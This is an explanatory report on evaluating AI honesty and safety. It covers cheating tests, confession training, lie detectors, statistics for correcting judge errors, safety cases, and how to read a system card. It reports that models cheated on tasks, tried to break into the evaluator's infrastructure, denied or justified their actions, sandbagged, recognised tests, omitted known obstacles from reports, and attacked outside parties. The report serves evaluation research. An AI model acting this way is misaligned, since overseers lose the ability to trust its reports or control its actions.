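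The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts to cheat by all five models, in 14.1 percent of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, so the difference between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but chance could explain the differences between models with adjacent rates.

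The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target and probed the testing software for answers. In one task that AISI had mistakenly made unsolvable, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or against the rules. It reports that the models "did not consistently acknowledge" their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Often a model acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. The news article *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) makes the answers sound worse, reporting that most models would not admit to having done anything wrong.

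Evaluators can score what a model did separately from what it later says it did. Suppose a model cheats in 60 of 475 runs. When asked about those 60, it admits cheating in 25, describes the action but calls it permitted in 20, and denies the action in 15. Its cheating rate is 12.6 percent, and its false denial rate among the runs with cheating is 25 percent. The 20 runs in which it calls the action permitted are disagreements about the rules, so evaluators should check how clearly the prompt stated those rules before treating any of these runs as dishonest.

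A false denial is not necessarily a lie, because the model may have lost track of what it did. Before asking about wrongdoing, evaluators can ask the model to list the commands it ran. If the list includes a forbidden command and the model then denies using it, forgetting is a poor explanation for the denial.

The models' written reasoning was not a reliable substitute for their reports. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87 percent of its cheating actions, because the model controls when it reasons in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40 percent of cases. In other cases, models' reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the models took the action anyway. The logs themselves are the surest evidence, and evaluators can also search old ones. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has built an AI tool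 to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating.

### Training models to confess

Direct questions may work better if developers train models to answer them honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a user, the model receives a further message requesting a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the original answer.

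In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model doesn't count reliably, so it writes "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences to make them look right. In its confession, it reports that the letter does not meet the requirement.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4 percent of the time. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions. If the model broke its instructions in 60 percent of cases, it failed to confess about 7 percent of its violations. If it broke them in only 10 percent, it failed to confess 44 percent. Anyone comparing two models on confessions therefore needs to know how often each one misbehaved.

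OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. The company also trained a model with a weak judge that was easy to fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. OpenAI argues that this happened because a true account, backed by evidence, is usually easier to produce than an invented one that will satisfy a judge.

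In *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic accepts this for today's models but does not expect it to hold for long. A model might reply that everything is fine, or admit only to something trivial. Checking that reply can be as hard as checking the original work, so a judge might reward a false confession. The objection is strongest for work that people can't verify, which is also where they would most like to rely on confessions. OpenAI calls the experiment a proof of concept, carried out with relatively little computing and data.

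Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) asked an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions about hidden goals, training to conceal them and gaming evaluations. It confessed on 17 to 27 percent of the questions, although nobody had trained it to do any of these things. Evaluators should put the same questions to a model that has nothing to confess, or they will mistake agreeable answers for true confessions.

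### Lie detectors

A lie detector assigns each statement a score for how likely it is to be a lie. Researchers often report its AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate lies from honest statements.

One behavioural method relies on questions unrelated to the suspected lie. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) asks a fixed set of them immediately after the statement and turns the yes-or-no answers into a score with logistic regression. If *x*ₖ is 1 for a yes to question *k* and 0 for a no, the estimated probability of a lie is

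1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + Σₖ *b*ₖ*x*ₖ)),

where training on known lies and honest answers sets the weights *b*. The detector needs neither the model's activations nor the true answer. Trained only on GPT-3.5 that had instructions to lie about facts, it also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, and on lies told to flatter users or sell products.

An even simpler method is to show a transcript to a model and ask whether it contains a falsehood. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, compared this with more elaborate techniques in five settings:

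- Claude plays a role that gives it a reason to lie, in prompts taken from MASK.
- Claude answers multiple-choice questions wrongly when the user seems to intend harm.
- A password-locked model underperforms at mathematics.
- A model follows an encrypted instruction and denies knowing about it.
- A model pursues a hidden goal that it has learned to conceal.

No technique was allowed to use labelled lies from the test settings, because nobody would have them in practice. Asking a model to classify its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best detector, a model first fine-tuned on general examples of honesty, reached 0.88. Probes on the model's activations did worse than simple prompting.

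The same training was more useful for making models honest than for catching their lies. Fine-tuning raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 percent, and prompts that encouraged honesty raised it further, to 65 percent. The model with the hidden goal improved least.

Detectors also tend to work only on lies like those they were trained on. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma models to answer whether they had just lied. On kinds of lie in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. A detector trained on models that claimed they couldn't draw pictures with text characters worked well on models that pretended to be bad at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The detectors had probably learned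 features of each setting rather than general signs of lying.

Larger models did better without any special training. Qwen3-235B identified its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while small models performed near chance. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" A model playing a role may tend to stay in character, and the third-person question does not require it to break character.

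### Lies that developers train into a model

Many of these tests use models that lie because a prompt gives them a reason to. Cooney and colleagues compared that case with models trained to lie. They first tested four detectors on 31 open models that lied because of a prompt, and all four worked better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to do something and deny it. One group worked out the user's gender and adjusted their answers to it, but claimed not to know it.

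*Balanced accuracy* is the average of two shares, the lies that a detector flags and the honest statements that it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. On the untrained versions of the same models, lying because of a prompt, the detectors' median balanced accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85. On lies from training it was as follows:

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | The model's written reasoning | 0.82 |
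| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations after a follow-up question about lying | 0.65 |
| Probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) | Activations | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | The probabilities the model gives to its answers | 0.50 |

The unrelated questions, which had seemed to generalize widely in 2023, did no better than guessing. Neither they nor Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe could detect the lies about gender, even when those lies came from a prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe detected the prompted lies and failed only when the same lies came from training, so fine-tuning caused that probe's failure.

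The judge was almost bound to do well, because it read the reasoning of models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to reason openly about the behaviour they would deny. The researchers had also selected training examples by whether the reasoning showed that behaviour. The result does not carry over to models like those AISI tested, whose reasoning often left out the forbidden action.

### The shortage of reliably labelled lies

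To train or test a lie detector, researchers need statements they know are lies, so they must show that the model believed something else. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because proving a hidden belief is already a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that some method can expose, so detectors will look better in these tests than they would against a model that hid its beliefs well.

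Training a model to say false things doesn't ensure that it is lying, because it may come to believe them or say them by reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie or conceal something, and for most families they found little evidence that the models believed otherwise. The researchers who built the models had usually checked only that they showed the intended behaviour.

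Labels are uncertain for untrained models too. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their candidate lies with full information about each case, about a quarter of the labels changed. They also checked GPT-5's labels against a human's, but used at most ten examples of each kind of lie. Agreement ranged from 60 to 100 percent.

One reply is to test for the belief with a task that depends on it. Wang and colleagues' model carried out new instructions in the same code as its encrypted instruction, which shows that it understood that instruction. Cooney and colleagues gave their models tasks where a hidden belief would help, without asking about it. The models that concealed their knowledge of the user's gender acted on that knowledge in 60 to 78 percent of these tasks. Such tests show that a model has the information, but not that it used the information when it made the false statement.

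Researchers disagree about whether password-locked models are lying when they give wrong answers. Wang and colleagues count these answers as lies, partly because the locked model, without the password, could pick out false statements in its own transcripts with an AUROC of 0.87. Cooney and colleagues suspect that most such models underperform by reflex. Wang and colleagues' other evidence is mixed. When they had the model continue its conversations, it called 77 percent of its wrong solutions wrong, but it also rejected 40 percent of its correct ones. The AUROC doesn't settle whether the model was lying, because a model can recognise an error on rereading that it did not notice while writing.

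Researchers can also check whether a probe has found something that affects behaviour. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) validate their probes on data with verifiable outcomes, then steer the model along the directions the probes learned. If steering changes the model's honesty, the direction affects behaviour and is not just an incidental feature of the text, though it may still represent something related to lying, such as playing a role.

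More varied data would also help. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses Liars' Bench, a public collection of labelled transcripts from 2025, to train a separate probe for each of four open models and test it on kinds of lie absent from its training data. Only one of the four models has data for all three of these kinds. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a month-long competition in July 2026 in which 19 teams tried to build the best detector for a test inspired by Liars' Bench. Such competitions can improve detectors, but they can't measure how well detectors work on lies that nobody has managed to label.

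The response that relies least on accurate labels is to use lie detectors for less demanding tasks. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that a detector could support confident claims about what an uncooperative model believes, from a weak one, that it could be one tool among several. On Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest models they tested, their best detector that used only one layer of the network and did not read the model's reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.84. Suppose it flags 84 percent of lies and clears 84 percent of honest statements, and that 100 of 10,000 statements are lies. It will flag 84 lies and 1,584 honest statements, so only about one flag in twenty will be correct, which is far too few to conclude from a flag alone that the model lied. But an auditor who reads only the 1,668 flagged statements will find most of the lies in about a sixth of the time needed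 to read all 10,000.

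## From scores to a safety claim

Like a lie detector, a judge model that counts cheating runs misses some real cases and flags some runs that involved no cheating, so the share it flags isn't the actual share of cheating runs. Evaluators have to correct the score for these mistakes and estimate how much it could have varied by chance before they base a safety claim on it.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

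A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean runs that it passes. If the true rate of cheating is *p*, the judge will on average flag this share of runs:

*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10 percent of runs. The corrected cheating rate is 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9 percent, which is about 59 runs in 1,000. The judge catches 53 of these, misses 6, and wrongly flags 47 of the 941 clean runs. Nearly half of its flags are false, even though it classifies about 95 percent of all runs correctly.

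This judge would flag about 5 percent of runs even if a model never cheated. If the observed rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, cheating has therefore fallen from 5.9 percent to roughly zero, rather than halved.

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a sample of transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts. Two people should label each transcript, because frequent disagreement between them means the scoring rule is unclear. The sample must not include transcripts that the evaluators used to tune the judge's prompt. It should include runs that the judge didn't flag, or nobody will find the cases it missed. Missed cases are scarce when the behaviour is rare. In the example, checking 200 of the 900 unflagged runs would turn up only one or two. Evaluators can add runs in which a log proves that the model broke a rule, although such cases may be easier than average to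 spot.

How often a judge agrees with people is not enough to show that the judge is reliable. MASK's 86.4 percent agreement, for instance, doesn't show which kind of error was more common. If a model cheats in 2 percent of runs, a judge that never flags cheating will agree with people 98 percent of the time.

Evaluators should also revalidate the judge for each new model. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that some successful simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra contained no written reasoning, only commands. A judge that does well when a model writes out its reasoning may miss much more when it sees only actions.

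The error rates are estimates too. If the judge wrongly flagged 10 of 200 clean transcripts, its specificity could plausibly lie between 91 and 97 percent. The corrected rate would then lie between about 1 and 8 percent, before allowing for any other uncertainty.

### Intervals and rare events

For an observed rate *r* in *n* independent runs, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

*r* ± 1.96 √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*).

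If a model cheats in 60 of 200 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval is 30 percent plus or minus 6.4 points. This calculation uses the normal approximation, which is inaccurate for rates near 0 or 100 percent. For those rates, evaluators should use an exact method or Wilson's interval, which most statistical software provides.

Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. Suppose the 200 runs consist of ten runs in each of 20 scenarios. If the model always cheats in some scenarios and never in others, the extra runs add nothing to what 20 runs would have shown about other situations. In less extreme cases, a standard approximation for the effective number of runs is

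*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 200 runs are worth about 36, and the margin grows from 6.4 to about 15 points. Running 40 scenarios five times each would cut it to 11 points at the same cost.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends calculating standard errors by cluster whenever test items are related, and reports that this makes them more than three times as large on some popular benchmarks. He also recommends comparing two models item by item on items both have attempted, since a hard item lowers both scores.

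When no events occur in *n* independent runs, the upper 95 percent bound on the event rate is about 3/*n*. The bound is the rate *p* at which *n* runs would have a 5 percent chance of producing no events, so it solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A result of 0 in 300 is therefore consistent with a rate of up to 1 percent, or 10,000 events in a million uses. Real rates of misbehaviour can easily be lower than that. Transformer puts GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of objectionable actions in replayed coding tasks at about 1 in 400. At that rate, a test with 300 tasks would find nothing almost half the time.

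The bound also rises if the runs are related or the judge misses cases. If the 300 runs came from 30 scenarios and the model behaves the same way in every run of a given scenario, the bound is closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 raises the original bound from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent.

Larger tests can rule out proportionally lower failure rates. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Even a perfect record on that many independent tasks could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 18,000. Astra did not have a perfect record, but it received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the claim that Astra is better than Sol on these tasks, but it is harder to show that serious failures are rare enough to accept.

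### What each kind of result supports

Even a precise score supports only a claim about the property that the test measured:

| Result | Claim it can support | What could undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Success on unseen capability tasks | The model has at least this much ability | Leaked answers or a faulty grader |
| Repeated failure after strong elicitation | A stated kind of attacker probably can't get this ability from the model | Better elicitation or sandbagging |
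| A controlled trial with a narrow interval around no effect | The model gives people like the participants little help with this work | Different users or a newer model |
| Few bad actions in staged tests | The model rarely acts this way in situations like those staged | Missing situations or evaluation awareness |
| Few bad actions in replayed real tasks | The model will rarely act this way for similar users | New kinds of use or unrealistic simulated tools |
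| Few wrong answers on a factual test | The model is reliable on similar questions, given that scoring rule | Contamination or a different cost of error |
| Few contradictions between neutral and pressured answers | The model rarely contradicts its stable beliefs under those pressures | Evasion, omission or missing beliefs |

To conclude from any of these claims that a model is safe to release, a developer also needs an argument that connects test results to a level of risk. A *safety case* sets out this argument and its evidence. Operators of nuclear plants and railways also produce safety cases.

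Goemans and colleagues distinguish three arguments that an AI safety case might include. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause a given harm even without safeguards. A control argument is that existing safeguards would prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the system wouldn't cause the harm even if it could.

### The inability argument for cyber risk

Goemans and colleagues begin their template with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then narrow that claim until a test result can support it. They split broad claims into parts and replace claims about the real world with claims about proxy tests. At each step they record *defeaters*, reasons the argument might fail.

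The developer first turns the general risk into specific risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a technical person with no security expertise match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests at least the easiest routes to harm. If the model can't help with those, Goemans and colleagues consider it unlikely to be dangerous through other routes.

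This step fails if the list is incomplete, and some attack methods are secret for national security reasons. The appeal to the easiest routes is also weaker for models than for people, since a model may fail at something a novice finds simple and succeed at something experts find hard. No tests exist for wholly new kinds of attack, so the template covers them with a plan to monitor the model after release and withdraw it if necessary. But harm may come before the developer responds, withdrawing a product loses the developer money, and nobody can recall open weights.

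Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use hacking puzzles, with one set for discovering flaws and another for exploiting them. To set the pass mark, evaluators estimate how non-experts and apprentices would score with only a search engine. The model must not raise a non-expert's score to the apprentice's level.

A developer eager to release a model may choose tasks that the model does badly on, and outside review of the tasks can help prevent this. The human scores may also mislead, because study volunteers lack an attacker's motives. Separate scores for discovery and exploitation may not show what someone could do by combining the two skills.

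Finally, evaluators show that the model stays below the pass mark under elicitation that matches the attacker's. This step can fail if the elicitation is inadequate or the model sandbags. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found examples of sandbagging, according to Financial Express, so the 2024 assumption by Goemans and colleagues that leading models were very unlikely to be capable of it is out of date. The template relies on fine-tuning as evidence against sandbagging, but later experiments with locked models show that fine-tuning often recovers hidden ability and sometimes fails.

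The template treats each claim as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions could attach probabilities. Suppose a developer is 90 percent sure of each of four claims: the list of risks is complete, the tasks are good proxies, the pass mark is right, and the elicitation was adequate. If the claims are independent, the whole argument has only about a 66 percent chance of holding. The other 34 percent is the chance that the test results fail to support the conclusion, not the chance of a disaster, since the model may be safe even if the argument fails.

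### Arguing from low propensity

If a model has a dangerous ability, its developer cannot use an inability argument. The developer has to show that safeguards will hold, that the model rarely does harm when it could, or both.

An argument from low propensity starts with a list of situations the model will encounter in use. The developer tests the model on a sample of them, measures the rate of bad behaviour, and multiplies the upper end of the confidence interval by the expected number of uses. This gives a high estimate of how many bad events to expect. The argument holds only if that number is acceptable given how bad each event could be, and if the model behaves in use as it did in the test.

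An argument from propensity has different weak points from an inability argument, because a propensity may change with one sentence of instructions, while a model that can't exploit a flaw can't do so under any instructions. AISI tested whether models would attack outside parties during simulated security work. Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack through other people's software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did this substantially less often when the testers told it that anything not specifically listed was out of scope. A safety claim based on tests with those clearer instructions would not cover a customer who forgot to include them.

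Evaluation awareness is another problem. Transformer quotes Apollo Research's conclusion that, because GPT-6 Astra recognised tests so often, "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment. More realistic tests can reduce it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) presents a scaffold whose transcripts the tested models couldn't reliably distinguish from real use. The scenarios varied the reason for the research, the type of activity, the threat of replacement and the model's autonomy, but Souly still lists scenario coverage and evaluation awareness among the limitations.

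A low rate with ordinary users is also weak evidence about hostile ones, who choose the situation and can keep trying. Developers are reluctant to depend on propensity alone. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it restricts models heavily during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These tests support a control argument only if the attackers are at least as good at breaking out as the model that the safeguards have to contain.

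### Reading OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra

A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what safeguards it applied. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Readers have to sort the evidence in system cards themselves, because chapter titles don't always match the property measured. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a separate chapter on hallucination, but its tests of deception and of reasoning about the test are both in the alignment chapter.

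The capability ratings use thresholds from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which "Critical" is more serious than "High". OpenAI rates both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reports. It rates Astra High for AI self-improvement and Sol below High. The self-improvement tests include finding out why research experiments failed, writing fast programs for an OpenAI chip and speeding up the training of a small language model.

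To rate Astra High for self-improvement, OpenAI needs evidence that the model can do certain things, which its successes provide. To rate Sol below High, or either model below Critical in biology, OpenAI needs an inability argument, which raises all the difficulties of elicitation. Low ratings therefore need the most evidence of elicitation.

According to Mowshowitz, scores on OpenAI's biology tests for the High level fell slightly from GPT-6 Astra's, while scores on its tests for the Critical level rose slightly overall. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra recognised the tests and was effectively sandbagging. That is possible, but different tests can disagree for ordinary reasons, and these scores alone aren't enough to distinguish sandbagging from weak elicitation.

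OpenAI reports that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. This supports the claim that alignment changed little in the tested situations, but it doesn't show that the rate of misaligned behaviour is low enough, or that the models are equally safe in work that only the newer ones can do. OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) had worsened, and adjusted what the models refuse. Jailbreak resistance is a safeguard, so this evidence belongs with the control argument.

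The main honesty finding is less favourable. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This may be deception by omission, as in the report of 37 passing tests. To judge how serious the change is, a customer would need to know how often each model omitted a known obstacle in jobs that had one to report.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, and written signs may understate the true rate because models can sometimes alter their written reasoning. Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra could already alter its reasoning as instructed in 60.9 percent of tests with medium-length reasoning, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The awareness findings don't show whether the alignment scores are too high or too low, but they weaken those scores as support for a low-propensity argument.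 They weaken the Critical rating for cybersecurity much less, because a model can't fake a working exploit by recognising a test.

### What outsiders could check

Outside organisations tested some of OpenAI's capability claims with their own methods. Mowshowitz reports that AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier in cybersecurity, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Both results are compatible with a Critical rating, since OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. They differ mainly on how much the model improved between versions.

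Evidence that depends on OpenAI's own material is much harder for outsiders to check. They can't repeat a test built from the company's failed experiments unless OpenAI shares the code and logs, or one that replays employees' conversations unless it shares the conversations. They also have to trust the company's account of its internal monitoring.

Late changes to safeguards are another difficulty, because outside results from before a change describe a version that customers never used. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI also adjusted GPT-6.2's refusals after testing.

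### A reporting checklist

An evaluation report should contain enough detail for a reader to derive the claim from the score. For example, a hypothetical test might check whether a coding agent edits protected payment code without approval, using the judge from the earlier example, which has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Propensity to edit protected code without approval, when the agent could finish or report the job without doing so |
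| Model version | The exact release and date, with the scaffold, standing instructions and safeguards that customers get |
| Elicitation effort | None intended to encourage the edits. A separate check confirmed that the agent could make them |
| Scenarios | 300 different repair jobs, drawn at random from a stated collection and run once each |
| Scoring rule | Any attempted edit counts, including a failed one. Reading the file doesn't |
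| Judge error | Sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, estimated from transcripts that people labelled without seeing the verdicts |
| Interval | The judge flagged 30 runs (10 percent). The corrected rate is 5.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 10 percent before allowing for uncertainty in the judge's error rates |
| Scope of the claim | Staged repair jobs like these, with this version and scaffold. The result gives no rate for real customers, or for users who encourage the edits |

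For a capability test, the entry on elicitation should be much longer. It should identify the attacker, the techniques the testers tried and the budget, and record whether scores were still rising when the testers stopped.
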